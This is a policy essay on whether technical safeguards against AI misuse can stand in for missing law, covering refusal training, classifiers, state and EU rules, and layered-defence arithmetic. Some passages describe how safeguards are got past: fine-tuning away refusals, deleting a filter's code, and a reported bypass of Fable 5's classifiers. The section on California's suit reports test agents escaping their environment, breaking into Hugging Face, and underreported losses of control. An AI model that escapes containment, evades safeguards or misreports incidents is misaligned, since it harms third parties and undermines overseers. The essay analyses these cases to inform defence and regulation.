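# Technical safeguards against AI misuse as a substitute for missing regulation

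## What the safeguards are and what misuse law is for

Technical safeguards against AI misuse are measures that engineers build into an AI model, or place around it, to make the model harder to use for deliberate harm. One example is a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent, and another is a filter that screens each request before it reaches the chatbot. Developers adopted most of these measures without being legally required to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most efforts to manage AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. How far can technical safeguards substitute for a misuse law that is missing, weak or unenforced?

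The claim that engineering can do the work of misuse law has three versions. The strongest is that safeguards can replace law, so legislatures need not act if the safeguards work well enough. A weaker version is that safeguards are a stopgap that limits misuse until legislatures catch up. The weakest is that safeguards complement law and are worth having only alongside it.

Few people seem to defend full substitution in print. The nearest proposal is probably *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which would protect developers that join a system of private oversight from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over harm done by users who misuse their models. Even that plan leaves statutes in force, and it relies on private governance as well as engineering. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, came close to the stopgap view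 at the first AI Safety Summit. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he described the company's policy of tying safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities and presented such policies as a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. A prototype is not quite a stopgap, since its main use is to teach legislators what to require. By 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wanted mandatory third-party testing and a government power to block a model's release, which is the complement view. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also takes that view, proposing layers of technical, operational and legislative safeguards.

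Different evidence would disprove each claim. The claim that safeguards can fully substitute for law is false if law has even one important function that no safeguard can perform. The stopgap claim requires safeguards to hold only for a while, but it also requires that the law eventually arrive. The claim that safeguards complement law allows for some misuse getting past them, and is wrong only if they achieve too little to be worth implementing.

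### Misuse

Misuse means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. Anderljung and Hazell use nearly the same definition in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) and point out that it excludes accidents and incompetence. It also excludes harm that a system causes on its own initiative. They concede that "harmful" is a political word and limit themselves to cases that large parts of society would recognise as harmful.

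According to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, attackers have already used AI to lead large-scale cyber operations, including state-sponsored espionage. AI-assisted biological attacks are a fear so far, and the essay mentions no case of one. Amodei worries that a model could coach a person of average skill through making and releasing a pathogen, correcting mistakes over weeks or months. Spear phishing is a kind of fraud in which a criminal writes to one chosen victim while posing as somebody the victim trusts. This used to be slow because the criminal had to research each target and compose each message. A language model does much of that work for very little money.

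These cases differ in how easily misuse can be recognized from the text alone. Detailed instructions for spreading a pathogen are dangerous in almost anyone's hands, but a friendly, well-informed email is dangerous only if the sender intends fraud. Anderljung and Hazell note how hard it is to tell a phishing message from ordinary marketing. A safeguard that judges only the text will therefore have more trouble with fraud than with pathogens.

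### Weights and release

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing hardware can run the model.

With a hosted model, the developer or a partner keeps that file on its own servers. Users send requests through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other software send them. Some hosts also let customers adapt a model through the API. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, the developer publishes the file, and anyone can download, run and change it. People often call such models open source, but this is usually wrong because most developers don't release the training data and code.

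Open release lets researchers without a large budget examine a capable model, lets speakers of minority languages adapt one, and lets users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But it is irreversible. OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which users of one platform were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it cannot withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

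A stolen hosted model would be much like an open-weight one, and the people holding it would have no reputation to protect. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025.

### What each technique does

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. Before training, the developer uses keyword lists and automated classifiers to remove documents on subjects such as weapons development, so that the model never learns what they contain. However, much hazardous knowledge is also useful. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice by an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines but might also help someone make a disease worse. A model may also infer the removed information from harmless documents.

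After its main training, a model has broad abilities but no consistent tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency through refusal training. They train the model on sample requests paired with suitable answers, some of which are refusals, then reward it for producing answers that human raters prefer or that another AI system rates higher under a set of written principles. Many developers also use adversarial training, in which they collect jailbreaks (prompts that get past the refusals) and train the model to resist them. These methods change the model's behaviour but leave its underlying abilities mostly intact, so a model that refuses to discuss a toxin may still contain a great deal of information about it.

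Unlearning tries to remove the ability itself from a finished model. The developer trains the model further, using methods meant to suppress particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. Researchers have tried it on knowledge relevant to biological weapons and on the ability of image generators to produce photorealistic nudes. Unlearning also prevents some legitimate uses of the model.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system, generally smaller than the model it protects. It scores a user's request or the model's answer for harmfulness and blocks whatever scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful exchanges but also more innocent ones. Some classifiers score an answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off partway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the model's own training as the first line of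 defence and such classifiers as now standard on the most capable models.

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a small dataset. Developers use it to instil refusals, a clinic might use it to adapt a model to medical notes, and someone who wants a model without refusals can use it to remove them. Only the dataset differs, so a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot use technical means alone to allow the clinic's use while preventing the removal of refusals.

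### Built-in and external safeguards

Data filtering, refusal training and unlearning are built-in safeguards. They shape the model's weights, so every copy has them. An owner who wants to remove them has to alter the model, which may or may not work. Classifiers, account checks and monitoring are external safeguards. They run as separate programs or procedures on the host's servers, so someone who runs the model at home runs it without them.

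The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* offers the closest official version of this division. It distinguishes between defences that are part of the model, which are hard to remove, and "scaffolding" that a developer may release alongside the model, which a user can trivially disable. For example, an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that, according to Anderljung and Hazell, users could switch off by deleting a few lines of code.

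Policy writing tends to blur the distinction between safeguards built into a model and those that run alongside it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, for instance, contrasts "model-level" safeguards with operational ones such as identity checks. Classifiers are not model-level, though a reader would naturally put them under that heading. A useful test is whether the safeguard would still work if a stranger ran the bare weights on a private machine. Refusal training would, at least until the stranger tampered with it, but a classifier would not.

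A probe is harder to classify as internal or external. It is a very small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes on the way to an answer. It counts as external, even though it reads values from inside the model, because it has its own parameters and somebody has to choose to run it.

External safeguards therefore depend on the host. A company that hosts someone else's open-weight model can add classifiers and account checks, but another company can host the same model without them. When a new jailbreak appears, the host can update a classifier for every user at once, whereas improved refusal training reaches only people who choose to replace their downloaded copies. We may thus learn very little about open-weight models from evidence that hosted ones resist misuse, and anyone claiming that safeguards can substitute for regulation has to specify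 which kind they mean.

### The functions of misuse law

Misuse law includes rules for the people who misuse AI and rules for the companies that make or supply it. Between them, these rules have six functions:

1. Prevent misuse before it does harm, for instance by restricting dangerous materials or requiring tests before a model's release.
2. Detect misuse that is under way or complete.
3. Deter people from trying, through the prospect of a penalty.
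4. Attribute the act to a person and punish that person.
5. Compensate the victims.
6. Bind every developer alike, so that the careful ones do not lose business to the careless.

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) treats the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as a basic question of policy design. Anderljung and Hazell arrange the options along a "Misuse Chain", from restricting the capability to limiting the harm to responding afterwards. They argue that societies mostly deal with deliberate harm at the later stages, leaving the police to find and punish crimes. One reason is that more facts are available by then. A question about breaking into a network may come from a thief or from the network's own security staff, and what the person does next usually shows which. The law restricts capabilities early when the potential harm is too great to wait, as with nuclear weapons and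 the ingredients of chemical weapons. Technical safeguards act mainly at this early stage for all kinds of misuse, including those where the law would ordinarily wait.

Safeguards are best suited to prevention, where their one advantage over a statute is that they act at the moment of the request, without needing police or a court, in every country where the host offers the model. Both built-in and external safeguards can do this in principle, but they can only restrict what the model itself contributes. Somebody who wants to make a toxin also needs ingredients and perhaps a company to synthesise them, and a law can restrict those.

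Detecting misuse requires a safeguard outside the model, because refusal training by itself keeps no records and alerts nobody. A host can keep logs, notice a pattern across many conversations and flag the account for human review. But it cannot see what a user later does with an innocent-looking answer.

Safeguards deter only weakly. Criminal law punishes attempts, and in Anderljung and Hazell's example, an incompetent assassin can still be charged with attempted murder. When a model refuses a request, the user loses only a few seconds and can try again. Hosts can close the account, but that is a light penalty unless they also check identities. Some people will give up because the effort is too great, but that benefit lasts only as long as the safeguard does, while the fear of prison does not depend on any one model's defences.

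Technical safeguards can help trace misuse to a user, but punishment is left to the courts. Account records, logs and watermarks, which are faint statistical patterns in generated text or images, can all connect an output to a user. Researchers have also given each copy of an image model's weights its own fingerprint, so attribution can sometimes be built into the model itself. The Frontier Model Forum lists referral to law enforcement among a developer's possible responses in severe cases, but a referral achieves little if no offence covers the conduct. Existing law often does cover it. A user who intentionally commits a crime using an AI system is liable for that crime, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that the user's prompts could serve as evidence. In such cases, the safeguards make existing law easier to apply.

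Technical safeguards don't compensate victims of misuse. Some companies, including some online shops, voluntarily repay defrauded customers, but a victim's right to payment comes from the law. Rules about who pays also affect how much companies spend on security. US law lets people whose credit cards are stolen dispute unauthorised charges above $50, and Anderljung and Hazell cite this as a reason for banks to invest in fraud prevention. Reformers disagree about whether to use liability to give AI developers a similar incentive. *Superintelligence Strategy* favours it as a way to keep developers improving their safeguards. The private-governance proposal would exempt participating firms from tort liability for users' misuse, which would leave the victim to pursue the user, if the user can be found.

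Safeguards cannot perform the last function, because a safeguard binds only the developer that installs it, and only until that developer removes it. Amodei reports that classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models, that some competitors do without them, and that nothing obliges a company to keep them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all kept their classifiers, but each can save money by dropping its own. Better engineering might reduce that temptation by making classifiers cheaper, but it cannot make a reluctant company install them, and a determined attacker needs only one capable model that lacks them. Anyone who argues that safeguards can replace law entirely would therefore need to identify something else that could bind the reluctant company, such as insurers, large customers or a private standards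 body, and explain why that company would submit to it.

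## Which legal controls on AI misuse exist and which are missing

Most of the serious harm a person can do with an AI model is already a crime, but the companies that supply the models have far fewer legal duties. In the United States, these duties are mainly to describe their safeguards, which don't have to meet any minimum standard. Once a developer has published a model's weights, hardly any law applies to the copies.

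### Laws on the person who misuses AI

Most criminal offences do not depend on the tool used, so a phishing email is the same crime whether the fraudster or a language model wrote it. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes breaking into a computer, and the wire fraud statute punishes swindling people by phone or internet. Anyone who makes or keeps a biological agent for use as a weapon, or attempts to, faces up to life in prison.

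President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 adds no new offences. It directs the Attorney General to give priority to using existing criminal statutes against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, or who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

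AI-generated intimate images needed a new statute because many older laws covered only real photographs. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish a real or realistically faked intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Neither rule is aimed at the company whose model generated the image. The Act also does not punish someone who makes a fake of an adult without publishing it or threatening to.

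Criminal law also tends to take effect late. A person who asks a chatbot how to culture a pathogen has probably not committed an offence yet, since an attempt generally requires both intent and a substantial step towards the crime. The police would have to learn of the question too, which depends on the host's monitoring if the model is hosted.

One federal statute could also apply to AI developers. It prohibits teaching anyone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, or distributing that information by any means, but only if the teacher or distributor intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. A company whose model answers millions of strangers will rarely know that about any of them, so the statute gives it little reason to install a classifier, and a duty on developers to prevent misuse has to come from elsewhere.

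### State laws on developers

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Act requires developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

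The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 leaves out most misuse (the enacted law is linked from AGORA's AI legislation database entry, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which the model does one of a few listed things. One is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another is carrying out a cyberattack with "no meaningful human oversight", so an attack that a criminal directs at each stage would seem to fall outside the definition. Ordinary fraud and fake intimate images also fall outside it.

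Even for the weapons cases, SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard. Analysts for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 omits SB 1047's proposed ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could publish a framework with weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it covers the required subjects.

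It would then have to follow its framework. Failure to do so is a violation, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable. But a developer can drop a safeguard by revising its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If classifiers add nearly 5% to the cost of running models, as Amodei says, a company that spent $1 billion a year running its models would save up to $50 million by removing them. The Act would make the removal public, which might embarrass the company, but would not forbid it.

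New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California* (2026) describes a similar duty on large developers to implement, publish and follow a framework. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, sooner than in California. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 also barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and she negotiated amendments that aligned the Act with California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

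The legislatures of California and New York both passed a substantive limit on release, and both governors resisted it. New York may yet require more than California does. Its amended Act gives the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The effect on safeguards depends on rules that the regulator has yet to apply.

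*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its other duties, such as publishing a framework and reporting incidents, largely follow the California and New York laws. Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027 (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), and the audits start in 2028. The audits assess compliance, so a developer could pass by following a framework that requires little of it.

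Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have together created essentially a national framework. That seems right for disclosure, because a company that publishes its framework in California cannot easily keep it secret in Texas. The argument is less convincing for safeguards, because none of the three laws sets a level of protection that could extend to other states.

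The state laws may also not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reports that the department has joined xAI's suit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a rather different kind of law from SB 53. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. It has not passed either of two proposals to do so. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, and a White House proposal listed in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) would override state laws without creating a new regulator.

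### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further than any of the American laws because it requires developers of the most capable models to reduce risk as well as describe it. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since 2 August 2025. All developers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them against attack, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk.

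The EU AI Act is vague about what counts as mitigation. A code of practice that independent experts submitted to the European Commission in July 2025 fills in much of the detail. The code lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offensive hacking among the risks that developers must consider. Its examples of mitigation include data filtering, refusal training, and filters on inputs and outputs. It also requires safeguards to be robust against jailbreaks and adversarial fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's duty to mitigate still applies to Meta, which must show by other means that it complies.

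The duties applied before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers over these developers took effect on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, the maximum is $300 million, which is enough to affect a decision to drop a classifier, whereas a $1 million penalty might not be. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

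The Act partly exempts open-weight models. A developer that releases one under a genuinely free and open licence need not prepare the technical documentation otherwise required, but must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a developer that publishes the weights of a very capable model has the same duty to mitigate misuse as a developer that hosts one. Its task is arguably harder, because under the code, safeguards should withstand fine-tuning.

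The Act covers much less once someone other than the developer modifies a model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so the Act's rules for general-purpose models will usually not apply to a person who does this, though that person may still commit a crime by using the modified model. A recall order would have little effect on copies already downloaded.

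### Federal orders and the White House accord

No US federal law requires AI developers to have safeguards against misuse. The White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It told agencies to design, by 1 August, a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a frontier model. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that the order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models.

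Several leading developers had already agreed to this kind of review. EY reports that in May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, announced voluntary agreements for access to their models before release. Such testing could improve safeguards considerably if companies act on the findings, but outsiders have trouble judging it. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still asking the president to publish the framework that supports the June order.

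The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is more specific about what companies should do. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
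2. An internal team checks that the monitoring and controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some in early December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

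These commitments are useful, and the external audits would come about a year before the ones in Illinois, but little compels companies to keep them. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord fits the stopgap view fairly well because it leaves open writing its measures into law later, although it doesn't promise this. It also covers only the companies that signed, which include no Chinese developers, and Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models.

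### Bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares three proposals for a federal AI regulator, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They would also leave stronger state laws in place, unlike the June draft and the White House proposal.

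Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would add these powers without setting binding federal safety standards. The regulator could stop a dangerous model, but no federal rule would specify in advance how good a developer's safeguards must be.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, a requirement the June order expressly does not impose. Approval before release matters most for open-weight models, because a regulator's objection is of little use once the weights are public.

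The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow the government to limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That rule would clearly cover a model that hacks a hospital during a test, but it is less clear whether it would cover a model that writes a fraudster's emails exactly as asked. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if it passed quickly, safeguards would have to work without them for a long time.

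### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can also judge a company's safeguards under laws that aren't about AI. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents were involved, according to the filing, and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets.

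The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns OpenAI's own experiments, not misuse by users. It acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases to the public, but alleges that the company deliberately omitted or removed those safeguards during testing and then failed to monitor what happened.

The suit matters for misuse because its title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people by promising strict controls it did not have. The complaint alleges, for example, that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. This deception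 argument would be harder to make against a developer that never claimed to have good safeguards.

Public nuisance concerns interference with rights that a community shares, so it does not have that limitation. Bonta argues that OpenAI's way of developing models endangers the public, whatever the company has said about it. If the court accepts this, another attorney general could try the same argument against a developer whose weak safeguards let criminals do damage. That would extend the argument considerably, because the harm would occur only through a criminal's own choice.

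Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and surrender profits from the alleged violations. He also wants each of the two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting the people the company misled could produce a much larger sum. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

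Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI comes closer to addressing misuse. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University and failures to protect children. Both suits concern harm or danger that has already arisen. They may frighten other developers into improving their safeguards, but until the courts rule, no developer can know what standard it has to meet.

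### Downloadable models

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The rule might have prevented foreign actors from obtaining the weights of hosted models, but it exempted published weights, so it would not have stopped anyone from releasing a model publicly.

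The state laws apply to large developers in much the same way whether or not they publish their model weights. These developers must have a framework, follow it and report on the model at release. Smaller developers are exempt from most of these duties. SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft, which serves no purpose once the weights are published.

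None of these laws obliges a person who downloads a model to leave its safeguards in place, though a licence might. Meta's terms for Llama forbid users to remove safety measures, but DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, which has no such condition. Because a licence is a private contract, the company would have to find the person and sue to enforce it. The table shows the position in December 2026.

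| | Binding | Voluntary | Proposed | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who misuse AI | Hacking, fraud, weapons and intimate-image laws | Hosts' own usage rules | No major change in the three bills | A general offence of seeking dangerous help from a model |
| Disclosure by developers | SB 53 and EU AI Act; RAISE Act and most of SB 315 from January 2027 | Early access for federal testers | Federal evaluations | Most duties on smaller US developers |
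| Safeguards on capable models | EU duty to mitigate systemic risk | White House accord | Federal power to block models; approval before release under the MONITOR Act | A US minimum standard |
| Downloadable models | Developer's duties at release; EU mitigation duty if the model has systemic risk | Developer's choice of licence terms | Federal power to block release | US export control on weights; a duty on downloaders to keep safeguards |

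## The view that technical safeguards can carry much of the load

In the United States, a model's protections against misuse are mostly whatever its developer chose to build. Some people defend this arrangement, arguing that good safeguards can prevent most serious misuse of the leading hosted models and have several practical advantages over a statute.

### Speed and reach

One advantage of a hosted model's safeguards is that they act before anyone suffers harm. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, a request that triggers a classifier goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is notified. An aspiring hacker whose request is flagged therefore gets at most what Opus 4.8 would provide, and nobody has to prove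 what the hacker intended.

A host can also apply the same classifier in every country without a treaty. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) explains why a treaty on building advanced AI would be hard to enforce. Satellites can spot a uranium enrichment plant, but from the outside a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather. Governments also have a military reason to cheat. These problems give only limited support to the case for safeguards, because a foreign developer that no treaty can restrain can also release a model without them.

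Hosts can change their safeguards quickly too. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only trusted partners could use. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), within eighteen days the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Legislatures rarely amend a statute that fast. But the government's order took effect the same day, so legal action was quicker than engineering here. It also affected far more people than the order targeted, because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time and had to switch both models off for everyone.

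Finally, a few companies build most of the strongest models, so a small number of decisions can protect many people. Anthropic said Fable had hundreds of millions of users. This advantage shrinks as other models catch up. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A classifier on today's best hosted model may therefore block access to an ability that people can download next year.

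### The layered-defence argument

The leading developers do not claim that their safeguards are unbreakable. OpenAI concedes that no system can prevent all misuse in cybersecurity without badly hampering the people who defend networks. Like most large developers, it therefore uses defence in depth, an approach borrowed from fields such as nuclear safety. The developer stacks several imperfect protections so that an attacker has to get past all of them.

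Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, gives the fullest recent version of the argument. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects somebody to find universal jailbreaks eventually. It therefore tries to ensure that any jailbreak either is narrow or takes a lot of resources to produce, and it relies on monitoring to detect and shut down the attacks that succeed. To make the monitoring possible, Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, a policy that it says hurts its relations with customers.

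The argument that a narrow jailbreak is tolerable assumes that serious misuse takes many steps. A criminal who wants to hold a hospital's files to ransom has to break in, spread through the network, avoid detection and encrypt the data. A jailbreak that unlocks help with one of these steps leaves the criminal to manage the others. Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past the classifier will usually reach only routine work. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this category because much weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

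In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been severe, but today it would score zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is a sensible way to measure uplift, but it means that jailbreaks of Anthropic's models would get lower ratings if a competitor released an equally able model without safeguards, even though the public would be no safer.

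Making jailbreaks hard to find and monitoring for misuse support each other. A person searching for a universal jailbreak normally has to try many prompts on the live system, and the host watches for the failed attempts. This works less well if the person can practise elsewhere. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, notes that some attacks developed on open models have also worked on closed ones. The layered-defence argument would fail for a given model if a universal jailbreak that was easy to obtain spread among criminals and they finished using it before the host noticed.

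### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose that a host uses refusal training, a classifier and account monitoring, and that each of these layers misses 10% of attacks (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, meaning that getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the others, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 attacks, 10 succeed. If instead every attack that gets past one layer gets past them all, 1,000 succeed, and the second and third layers add no protection.

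The truth is probably in between, but the midpoint is a poor estimate. Suppose that each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, that 2% of attacks use a trick that defeats every layer, and that the layers fail independently on the rest.

| Attacks that succeed, out of 10,000 | One layer | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures independent | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 2% of attacks defeat every layer | 1,000 | 205 | 200 |
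| Failures fully shared | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A fairly small shared weakness lets through about twenty times as many attacks as would get through if the layers failed independently, and a fourth layer with the same weakness hardly helps. The host would do better to add a layer that fails in different circumstances, even if that layer misses more attacks on its own.

Safeguards that fail together are a familiar problem in older fields. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes an accident in which a bomb fell from an aircraft that was breaking up. The fall disengaged one of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, and the break-up disabled two more. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for common weaknesses in seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, and tentatively concluded that the techniques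 share many. They did not study safeguards against misuse, so their result suggests that those safeguards may also share weaknesses but does not measure how many.

Shah and colleagues think that methods of detecting misuse have "somewhat decorrelated failure modes", but they add that research on combining them had not quantified the benefit. There is some reason to believe their claim, though it seems more plausible for monitoring than for a second classifier. Refusal training and classifiers both rely on the text of a conversation, so a request disguised as innocent may well fool both. Account monitoring can use other information, such as what the user asked last week, and a human reviewer may not fall for a trick that works on language models.

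Attackers can also try again. With a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, a person who makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the host closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance falls to 2%. But a person who can open 50 accounts again has about a 63% chance. The argument for layers therefore depends heavily on hosts knowing who their customers are.

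### Making misuse slower

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) makes the argument more precise by accounting for the time an attacker spends. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The expected harm per year is the number of attempts multiplied by the damage from a successful attempt and the average chance of success. That chance rises with the time a person spends, and safeguards lower it by making each stage of an attempt take longer.

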